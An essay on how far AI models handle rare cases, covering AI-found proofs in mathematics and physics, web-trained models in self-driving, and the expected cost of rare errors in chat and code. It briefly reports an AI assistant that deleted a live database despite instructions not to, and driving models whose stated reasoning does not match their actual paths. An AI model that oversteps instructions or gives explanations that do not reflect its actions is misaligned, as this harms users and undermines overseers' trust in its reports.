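The agents relied heavily on physicists' published work. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, and the leading agents could mostly reproduce these from memory, which is why they did only slightly worse without web search. The training data therefore covered the methods for these problems but not the answers.

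All the agents failed the same problem, which gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The problem's wording was slightly imprecise. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so differences of a few points in the table could be luck. GLM scored better without web access largely because, in its run with web access, an early sign error led to several wrong answers in a set of linked problems.

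### Two false conjectures

The physics problems required experts to adapt known calculations. Several mathematical results from 2026 went further, because nobody had known the answers and most specialists had expected different ones.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs can't keep growing as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements in which the number of pairs does grow that fast for some fixed ε. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof. In its worked example, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed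 ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system, the Gaussian integers. The model replaced it with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in coding theory, and another step resembles an argument from a paper on a different problem. Alon and colleagues identify the growing complexity of the number systems as new. The model was combining ideas, but they came from distant fields and supported a conclusion that most experts rejected.

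Thomas Bloom, one of the paper's authors, says people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, think the old grid worth generalising, and know a good deal of advanced number theory. Timothy Gowers, another author, measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Gowers guessed that this proof would need fairly short hints and that AI may have an advantage on certain kinds of problem, but also expected AI to soon solve problems for which such explanations would be less convincing.

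The other result is a faster way to solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, report that Claude found it after an Anthropic employee had given the model a different task, verifying and improving some cryptographic constructions. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

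The textbook method for 3SUM takes time proportional to n². After decades without a substantial improvement, many computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this would save about 1% of the time if the new method had no extra overhead, but its overhead is enormous. The result matters because it refutes the hypothesis, along with a similar one about finding shortest paths in a network.

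The algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which repeatedly breaks the calculation into smaller ones. When only some entries of the result are needed, the new algorithm skips every branch that does not contribute to them. Researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem of this kind, but they did so to argue that the problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities, without success.

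Some discoveries depend more on search than on any of the three explanations. Another 2026 result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about maps defined by polynomials. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the example as remarkably simple and suggests that the hard part was finding it among an enormous number of possibilities.

### What is left of "only interpolates"

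These results show that deep learning can give answers that are not close to those in its training data. Nearly everything written about the unit distance conjecture treated it as probably true, so a system that stayed close to that literature would have tried to prove it.

If combining published methods is still interpolation in a larger space, as a sceptic could argue, then interpolation can settle a question that specialists had failed to answer for eighty years. Calling it interpolation therefore no longer gives a reason to expect language systems to stall. Marcus's networks from the 1990s failed at the much simpler task of copying a final binary digit that had never been 1 in training.

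The evidence does not rule out the weaker version of premise 2, that errors become more common further from the training data. The weaker agents' mistakes in the physics test fit it well. Announcements of solved problems can't refute it, because they don't show how many similar problems the same systems failed to solve.

All these tasks also had precise statements and allowed plenty of time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once on a proof that fluids obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. They used about 130 billion output tokens, some 8,000 times as many as Claude's session on 3SUM. OpenAI's staff gave some groups of agents the statement to prove and others its opposite, and passed useful ideas between groups. Few users could devote that many resources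 to a rare request, and a robotaxi at a flooded road has only seconds to decide what to do.

Chandra and colleagues add that a well-posed calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a good question about it. In their experience, agents that get stuck are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem, and they tend to propose questions about dull details. Chandra and colleagues did not measure this, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

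### Marcus on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

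Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on brute force and did not carry over to much else. He also criticised the proof's length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the true length was 60,000 pages and that Alpöge later called the larger figure a joke.

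Marcus is right that human guidance makes the Riemann proof weaker evidence about what a model can do alone. This objection does not apply to the unit distance and 3SUM results, which the models found without human help after they started. Some of the discoveries also did not depend on Lean. Anthropic used it to check the 3SUM results only after the paper was complete, and OpenAI's agents had found their Navier–Stokes argument before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

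Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Mathematicians can verify a proof with certainty, but nobody can do that for most business or medical decisions. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew a more alarming conclusion from the fact that proofs can be checked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Both men expect progress to depend on testing, but they disagree about how far beyond mathematics it will reach. Software is an obvious extension, since a computer can run a program's tests. Marcus's preferred challenge, which he described to Hoffmann, is harder to score. An AI would watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as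 they did or why a line was funny.

### How much of the success was coverage

Language models succeed on rare facts almost entirely because those facts are in their training data. Their success on the physics problems owes little or nothing to training on the answers, apart from possible leaks, but training on the methods was essential. GPT-6 Astra's 46 correct answers without web search show how much of the literature it had learned. The mathematical results similarly combine published parts with an unpublished conclusion.

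That coverage existed because physicists and mathematicians publish their methods in detail. Fields where experts pass on skills by demonstration leave much less written material for a model to combine. Premise 2 is therefore most likely to hold where the method itself is rare or unwritten and a computer can't check practice attempts.

It is still unknown how much of a language model's ability to do rare tasks comes from combining things it has read and how much comes from practice. Kandpal and colleagues showed how to measure the effect of coverage on a model's knowledge of facts, by deleting the relevant documents and training a second model. A developer could test a method in the same way by removing every document that explains it but keeping those that describe its parts. They could then train one copy of the model with practice tasks and one without. Combination would be enough if the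 copy without practice could still work out the method. If only the copy with practice could, much of the recent progress would depend on having tasks that a computer can check.

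## Models trained on web data at work on rare road events

The web has many news reports, driving manuals and videos about strange events on roads, such as floods, escaped animals and people in costume. A single fleet's cameras seldom record any one of these events. Models may be able to learn from this material the common sense that sceptics found missing from the driving systems of 2017 and 2018.

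### Common sense "for free"

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this idea with Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Patel presented it as an objection that people make to comparing other uses of AI with self-driving. They argue that much of the delay in self-driving came from having to build reliable perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving a car down the road. AI developers, they say, now get these abilities "for free" from language models and from vision-language models, which train on images and text together and can describe a scene and reason about it in words. Introducing AI to a new field should then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

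Karpathy told Patel that he wasn't sure how much the new models could do without extra work. He agreed that they were more general than a driving system, but said they were "still pretty fallible" and doubted that they offered "magical generalization completely out of the box".

However, Karpathy's experience supports part of the claim. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project was too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. Later agents succeeded by starting from a language model, and a driving system might benefit in the same way.

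The objection combines two abilities. One is understanding what a scene means and what a sensible driver would do, which people write about all the time. The other is turning that understanding into a path accurate to within a metre or so, which web pages contain little about.

### Three uses of web-trained models

Waymo described the structure of its driving model in December 2025 and added details in 2026, but it gave no figures for how much the web-trained parts help. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who wrote the August 2026 post, said he wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios points out that this argument also suits a company with a long head start.

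The first use is interpreting odd scenes, which works roughly like this:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with lasers) to work out which objects are around the car.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Gemini and then on Waymo's driving data, examines the camera images for meaning.
3. A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

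Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be clear, so the first component finds room to pass, but the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show a similar case. A vision-language model was asked what was happening in a street scene, and its answer described a car flipped onto its roof, blocking the streetcar tracks, with emergency responders there.

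In August 2026, Waymo wrote that vision-language models trained on web data provide "hints" in situations far outside the car's standard training data, but lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own. Its example was a police officer's hand signals at a collision. Three months later, Waymo recalled its fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall alone doesn't show whether the vision-language model misread the signals or another part of the software overrode it.

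The second use is distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs. Waymo does this with its large models for driving, simulation and evaluation, and the small driving model runs in the car. A recording of a rare scene shows only what one driver did, whereas a large model can produce an output for every variation engineers create. However, the small model may copy the large one's mistakes, and it is trained only on the scenes it receives.

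The third use is creating scenes that the fleet never recorded. A generative world model produces a scene and updates it in response to what the car does. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that match its camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and its users, or describe what they want in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's demonstrations include a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

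### Scores on recorded clips

Most public tests of driving models use recorded clips. The model receives camera images up to a certain moment and proposes a path for the next few seconds. A program then compares this path with one or more reference paths. These tests are open-loop because no car drives the proposed path.

For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues had trained raters mark three possible paths in each scene out of 10. The raters took off two points for a major fault, such as a late reaction, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. The Rater Feedback Score gives a model's path the mark of a reference path if the two are close enough. Otherwise the mark shrinks:

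score = r × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here r is the raters' mark, and d is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. The program calculates d separately for sideways and lengthways distances and uses the larger value. At higher speeds, the permitted sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. If a path is then 2.7 metres to one side of a reference path marked 10, d is 1.5 and the score is 3.2. The program keeps the best of the three results, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

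| Model | Includes a language model | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, with adjusted reasoning | Yes | 8.14 |

The last figure, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), was the best published score in October 2026. Models with a language component lead, but *DriveMA* (2026) lists RAP, which has none, only 0.04 points behind DriveMA's best model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web data, because a planner without a language model may still use an image encoder trained on web images.

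*Poutine* (2025), which describes the winner of that year's Waymo challenge, reports a score of 8.13 for the paths the cars actually took. That figure probably comes from the validation clips, because Waymo hides the outcomes of the test clips. If the two sets are similar, the best models have roughly matched the recorded drives on this measure, and the score is of little further use for ranking them.

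The average score doesn't show that the models are as safe as the recorded drivers. A path that turns right when every reference path turns left gets the minimum score of 4. If one path in forty became disastrous and its score fell from 8 to 4, the average would fall by only about 0.1.

In *Poutine*, web-trained models that skipped an extra stage of training on driving videos did worse than every version that included it. A version whose driving videos all came from Japan scored 7.74, so the videos did not have to come from Waymo's cities. Xu and colleagues found that training a Gemini-based model on their rare clips raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22, and that adding more camera views raised it by another 0.08.

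### Stated actions and planned paths

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports tests on the thousand-scene KITScenes LongTail dataset. Its multi-maneuver score gives 10 for a path like an expert's, 7 for the right path at the wrong speed, 4 for a safe path that does not follow the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. Jerky or winding paths in the top three categories lose up to two points.

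Two general-purpose models without specialised driving training, Gemini 3.6 Flash (4.2) and GPT-5.6 Luna (4.1), outscored two conventional driving networks, UniAD (3.3) and DMAD (3.5). None of the four had trained on the dataset. This supports the idea that models learn something useful about rare road scenes from web data, although Alpamayo 2, a specialised driving model that also reasons in words, scored highest at 5.1.

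The KITScenes researchers then checked whether each model's proposed path matched its written reasoning. A classifier extracted steering and acceleration actions from the reasoning, and a program compared them with the path. In one example, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed, so it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path continued straight at the same speed. Depending on the model, the path matched all the stated actions in only 3% to 50% of scenes.

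When a model's stated actions disagreed with its driving, the stated actions were usually better. The researchers fed the stated actions into a simple model of a car's motion and scored the resulting paths. This improved the results of eight of the ten models, so their stated actions contained some useful knowledge that was missing from their driving.

The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners. Their paths tended to be better than their stated actions, and hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path slightly improved their scores. The paths got only moderately worse even when the researchers made the written reasoning nonsensical. So a plausible explanation from such a model is weak evidence of why it chose a path.

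### Recognising objects and locating them

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on understanding and position. Their dataset, first released in May 2026, contains 20,000 clips from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. They questioned general models about the scenes, then trained open models on similar questions and tested them again. The table shows the share of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

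| Task | Gemini, no added training | Qwen, no added training | Qwen, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about geometry | 69% | 41% | 92% |
| Choosing a driving decision | 55% | 54% | 70% |
| Judging the risk of other actions | 38% | 45% | 82% |
| Giving an object's coordinates | 2% | 0.1% | 46% |
| Predicting motion over five seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before training on driving questions, the models could often choose the right description of a scene but almost never gave accurate positions. The training helped a great deal, though part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Newer general models may also have narrowed the gap.

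The last row is a very strict test. A prediction counts only if its average error over the five seconds is at most one metre. Some failures may be unavoidable, because a pedestrian may not yet have decided where to go.

The decision questions also involve some hindsight, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the reference explanations with access to the car's later path. Human experts checked the drafts. The explanations cover what the driver did, which may not have been the only good choice.

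Huang and colleagues also tested whether learning to answer such questions improves driving. Their planning score is

collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity)

The first two terms measure whether the path avoids at-fault collisions and stays on the drivable road. A zero on either makes the whole score zero. The last term measures similarity to the recorded drive. A path that gets full marks for safety and comfort, 90% for progress and 60% for similarity scores 77 out of 100.

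A model trained only to plan paths scored 65. Adding training questions about positions, decisions and the risks of alternatives raised the score to 73 and reduced the average distance from the recorded path from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. The model wrote no reasoning while planning, so the benefit came from what it learned in training. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote its reasoning first did no better than one that didn't. This suggests that explanations of rare scenes are useful training data. Fleets' recordings do not contain these explanations unless somebody adds them.

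### When the path moves the car

An open-loop test checks the path a model plans on a recorded clip, and a good result does not show that the model drives safely. If the model steered half a metre too far left on the road, its next camera image would show the car half a metre out of place, and the model would have to correct the error. Other drivers might brake or swerve. The recording stays the same whatever the model plans, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

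In a closed-loop test, the model's path moves a simulated car and determines the next image. KITScenes reports a correlation of 0.59 between its open-loop score and a closed-loop one, so each score accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

Seo and Joa's experiments show that the two kinds of test can give opposite results. They varied how strongly Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning influenced its path, in a simulator reconstructed from real drives. Removing the reasoning improved the open-loop score by 3%. On the closed-loop test, however, the model passed 243 of 300 scenes without the reasoning, down from 252, and at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. A developer relying on the open-loop result would have chosen the version that crashed more. The two tests used different sets of scenes, and each closed-loop scene ran only once per version, so chance may explain some of the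 difference.

The best version adjusted the reasoning's influence at each step of the calculation. It passed 262 scenes but failed 38 that lasted only ten seconds each, and it had seven at-fault collisions.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models on unfamiliar events in the CARLA simulator. It paired each familiar route with one that was identical except for a single change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, which includes a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar but no language model, fell from 79% to 61%. Web training alone therefore did not prevent SimLingo's success rate from falling on unfamiliar events.

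One test placed a wall across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. All four of the stronger models that the researchers analysed failed this test completely, including the one with lidar. In another test, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. One model, TransFuser++, sometimes detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed. Another, PlanT 2.0, also failed often, even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of objects.

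These results support Marcus's "don't run into big things" argument better than the overturned-trailer crash did, because detection wasn't always the problem. But they come from research models trained in a fairly uniform simulator, so they don't show how Waymo's cars would respond.

### What a simulator leaves out

Closed-loop simulation lets engineers test a car on a flooded street without risking anyone's life, and repeat the test with deeper water, worse light or a stalled van. But the simulation can include an unknown hazard only if the generating model can produce it.

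Training on web video greatly loosens this limit. Waymo notes that most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, so they have little basis for creating events that its cars never encountered. A model that has learned from videos of floods and elephants can add a flood or an elephant to a street in Phoenix. Mobileye's Genario, by contrast, varies failures that Mobileye has already found.

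If a world model could generate 90% of the kinds of surprise that Koopman's second fleet faces, all equally common, and the fleet's company fixed every one of those, surprises would fall from one per million miles to one per 10 million. Simulating a trillion more miles with the same model would not reduce them further, because the model would never generate the remaining kinds.

A scene may also look right but omit the detail that matters, such as the dog's leash that Koopman could not see. A model trained on videos might generate the dog and its owner but not the leash. The simulated car could then drive between them unharmed, and training would reward it for doing so.

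Older videos also lack the pranks that pedestrians play on driverless cars. Waymo accepts that real driving is still necessary, and says that driverless operation reveals new situations that people or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over".

An engineer has to request an unusual scene or wait for the model to generate it by chance. Simulating a tornado is easy once someone has described it, but that doesn't show that the simulator would have revealed the danger beforehand. A company could measure this by saving a copy of its simulated scenes, recording the next thousand surprises on the road, and checking how many the saved scenes already included.

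### A different kind of tail, or missing data

The tests suggest that a shortage of suitable data explains much of the difficulty with rare road scenes. People had already described and filmed overturned cars, fires and floods, but the early driving systems did not learn from this material. Models that have learned from it can often recognise such a scene and name a reasonable response. To this extent, the rare events in driving overlap with those in text, and Patel's objection is right.

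Models' difficulty with positions and speeds is also partly due to a lack of training data, as Qwen's gains after training show, but the web is the wrong source for that data. Companies with sensors on the road can collect more of it, although they still have to find the rare scenes in their recordings.

The larger difference is that each action changes what the car faces next. Coding agents also face the results of their own actions, such as an error message after a bad edit. But they can practise with the same compiler their users have, so a program that compiles during training will normally compile for the user too. A car practises on a simulated road, and even if it learns to cross floodwater there, it may drive into a hole hidden under real floodwater.

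## What a rare error costs on the road, in a chat and in code

Premise 5 of the sceptics' argument is that rare failures matter as much in language and other open-ended tasks as they do on the road. This could be false even if driving and language had identical long tails and their systems failed equally often, because a driving mistake can kill someone while a language mistake may only waste a minute.

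If cases come in kinds numbered by *i*, the expected loss per case is

Σ f_i × e_i × c_i

Here f_i is how often cases of kind i come up, e_i is the share of them the system gets wrong, and c_i is the average cost of such an error.

If rare cases make up 1% of the total and a system fails on 10% of them, one case in 1,000 goes wrong. A chatbot user who gets one of these answers may notice that it is nonsense and ask again. A robotaxi fleet that makes one decision per mile at this error rate and drives two million miles a week, about half of Waymo's weekly distance in 2026, would make 2,000 mistakes a week. Waymo's cars have about 1.3 injury crashes in that distance, so either they fail much less often than this or more than 99.9% of their mistakes hurt nobody.

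The cost of a mistake also depends on whether someone catches it in time. If d is the chance of catching it, r is the cost of putting it right and h is the harm it does if nobody catches it, then

c = d × r + (1 − d) × h

The table shows the weekly loss from 2,000 mistakes when each one that somebody catches costs $1 to put right.

| Chance of catching a mistake | Harm of $10 if missed | Harm of $1,000 if missed | Harm of $100,000 if missed |
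|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $2 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $3,800 | $202,000 | $20 million |
| 99% | $2,180 | $22,000 | $2 million |

Missing ten times as many mistakes does about as much damage as making each missed mistake ten times as harmful. In practice, harm varies much more than the share of mistakes missed. A wrong answer can do no harm or contribute to a death, whereas even a careful reviewer will struggle to catch more than 99% of mistakes. Catching mistakes is also worth much more when the harm is large. Raising the share caught from 90% to 99% saves $18 million a week in the last column but only $1,620 in the $10 column.

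A chatbot whose users catch 90% of its $10 mistakes loses $3,800 a week. A car that makes the same number of mistakes, at $100,000 each and with nobody to catch them, loses $200 million a week. To bring its losses down to the chatbot's, the car would have to make mistakes about 53,000 times less often.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula, multiplying the chance that an AI agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

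### What makes a mistake recoverable

People can recover from a mistake more easily if they have time to check the result before acting on it. A lawyer can spend an hour on a contract that a model drafted in a minute. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 13 metres every second, so nobody has time to review each steering change before the car makes it.

Tests that detect mistakes can replace much of this human checking. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes how the head of Shopify used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, software that the company had refined for 20 years. The agent ran about 120 experiments, and its changes made the main operations 53% faster. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the software's 974 existing tests. If an experiment broke something the tests covered, the agent could discard it and lose almost nothing.

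Retrying is much more useful with a reliable test that can pick out a working attempt. If an agent completes a task 60% of the time and makes five independent attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one works but only an 8% chance that all five do. Without a test, someone may pick a bad attempt. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks five times each and found that agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. Retrying won't help if the model never learned a fact it needs, such as a court's filing deadline.

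In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy noted that the same conditions make a task easy for models to practise. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at tasks where mistakes are already easy to correct.

A system can also avoid a mistake by declining to answer, but it needs a way to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. Good calibration is not enough. If a model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, it is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick which tenth to withhold. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones had improved on a customer-service test but not on a test of general assistance.

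### When stopping is the hazard

For a driverless car, the closest equivalent to a chatbot declining to answer when unsure is stopping. This worked when Google's car met the woman chasing a duck. Declining to answer usually leaves the user no worse off, but a stopped car is in somebody's way. Stopping in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing can be more dangerous than continuing, and Waymo's stalled cars have blocked whole intersections. At 65 miles an hour, a car needs about 60 metres to stop, even braking hard on a dry road, so it has to recognise a problem well before reaching it.

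The car is safer if it declines earlier, by refusing a trip during a flood warning or choosing a route without roadworks. But this prevents mistakes only by giving up the work, as when a chatbot turns down all questions about court procedure.

Stopping can do harm in software too. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Programmers often prevent this with transactions, which undo every step unless all of them succeed, but a car halfway across a junction can't undo the first half of its crossing. Refusing to answer can also be dangerous in a chat, for example if someone asks what to do about an overdose and has no time to look elsewhere.

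### The march of nines

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that self-driving had taken so long because of a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. According to Karpathy, each nine takes the same amount of work, and Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. If ε is the failure rate, the rule is

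work ∝ log₁₀(1/ε)

By this rule, the car that has to fail 53,000 times less often than the chatbot needs 4.7 more nines, which would take roughly a decade at Tesla's pace of about two years per nine. The dollar figures behind this are invented, but they show how a higher cost of failure can delay one system by years, even if both start out equally good.

The rule summarises one engineer's experience and implies faster progress than the learning curves derived earlier. Hutter's memorising learner needs 100 times as much data for each extra nine when the tail's exponent is 2. Each nine can take equal work only if data become much easier to collect as the project goes on, or if engineers find fixes for whole classes of failures.

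The more steps a task has, the more reliable each step needs to be. VentureBeat points out that failures compound in business software that works through a series of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 98%. These figures assume that the steps fail independently and that no later step catches an earlier mistake.

Karpathy thought that errors in production software, which people rely on, can do serious harm, as they can in driving. A mistake could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He made an exception for much of what he calls vibe coding, in which people accept an AI's code without reviewing it, often for small personal projects.

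Patel replied that people usually regard driving as the harder case. A human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles or seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be much harder to release. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. Patel also acknowledged that the comparison is flawed because an agent writes code constantly and would produce seven years' worth much sooner. Karpathy added that software engineering covers far more kinds of work than driving does.

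Besides arguing that web-trained models acquire common sense automatically, Patel raised two practical differences between cars and language models. A car has to respond almost immediately, which limits the size of the model it can run, and another copy of a language model costs much less than another car. Karpathy largely agreed and said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". These are good reasons to expect language models to spread faster than robotaxis, but they don't reduce the harm when a model's error leaks a database.

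Karpathy also said in the interview that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for employees and would need about a decade to get there. He soon changed his mind about coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

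This is consistent with the march of nines, because a tool can be useful long before it can be trusted to run unsupervised. Karpathy still advised programmers to watch coding agents "like a hawk" when the code matters, because the agents made subtle conceptual errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. In the formula, a programmer who watches closely provides a high chance of catching each mistake.

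### Costly faults in code

Security flaws are a good test of Karpathy's claim about software. A program can work for years until an attacker finds the one input that exposes its data.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks published security flaws that came from AI-written code. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78 among 46,831 advisories, or about one in 600. Of the 78, 43 were critical or high in severity. The monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

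Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, warned in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio, because many projects leave no trace of which code an AI wrote. Zhao estimated that the real number was five to ten times higher, which would be 1% or 2% of the advisories. To tell whether AI writes riskier code than people do, researchers would also need to know how much of the code AI had written, since a growing share could explain the monthly rise.

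Weaknesses are much more common than published flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, in which about 12% had at least one detectable weakness, and a set of tests that 45% of AI-written samples failed. The rare event is therefore an attacker finding a weakness that leads to something worth stealing. A company can't learn much about that risk from not having had an incident yet.

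Code review should catch many weaknesses, but the same paper cites evidence that developers trust AI-written code too much and skip careful review. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) calls reviewing the full volume of code "largely infeasible" and warns that an agent may imitate insecure code already in a project. Each flaw could then lead to more like it, so the mistakes would not be independent.

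*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-written code went into use before their teams fully understood it. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools. A large company also needs only one incident to count towards the 81%. The figure shows that such faults are widespread, but not how much they cost or whether human-written code would have caused fewer.

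In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) explains that the fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load, and that it was in use for more than three months before the outage in November. The outage was one of the largest software failures of the year, and Microsoft says it had nothing to do with AI agents. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that 430 million workers in 70 countries couldn't work for a whole day. If each of them lost just $20 worth of work, the total would be $8.6 billion.

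Karpathy is therefore right that a rare fault in widely used software can be extremely expensive, whoever wrote it. Most of the harm from such an outage ends when service returns, though some missed work can't be made up. A data leak is more like a serious crash, because the company can fix the flaw but can't get the data back from the thieves. Deleted data fall in between, because the damage depends largely on whether someone kept a backup. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

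Software can also lose its main advantage over driving, the time to check. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to rush to fix them before attackers use similar models to exploit them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked bank outages in November 2026, and an outage at the National Security Agency, to botched fixes of this kind. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Delaying an update to test it leaves the flaw open, so stopping is a hazard here too.

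### Wrong answers that nobody catches

The chatbot user in the first example noticed the mistake and asked again. That is realistic if the answer is nonsense or a recipe calls for a kilogram of salt. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, and someone who relies on a false filing deadline may find out only when the court rejects the form.

Models get rare questions wrong more often, and users have fewer other sources to check the answers against. Suppose rare questions are 1% of the total, and a chatbot fails on 10% of them but only 1% of common questions. Suppose also that users catch 95% of the mistakes on common questions but only 20% of those on rare ones.

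| Per million questions | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that nobody catches | 495 | 800 |

The rare questions produce 9% of the wrong answers but 62% of the wrong answers that nobody catches. Averaging the chance of catching a mistake over all questions would hide this difference.

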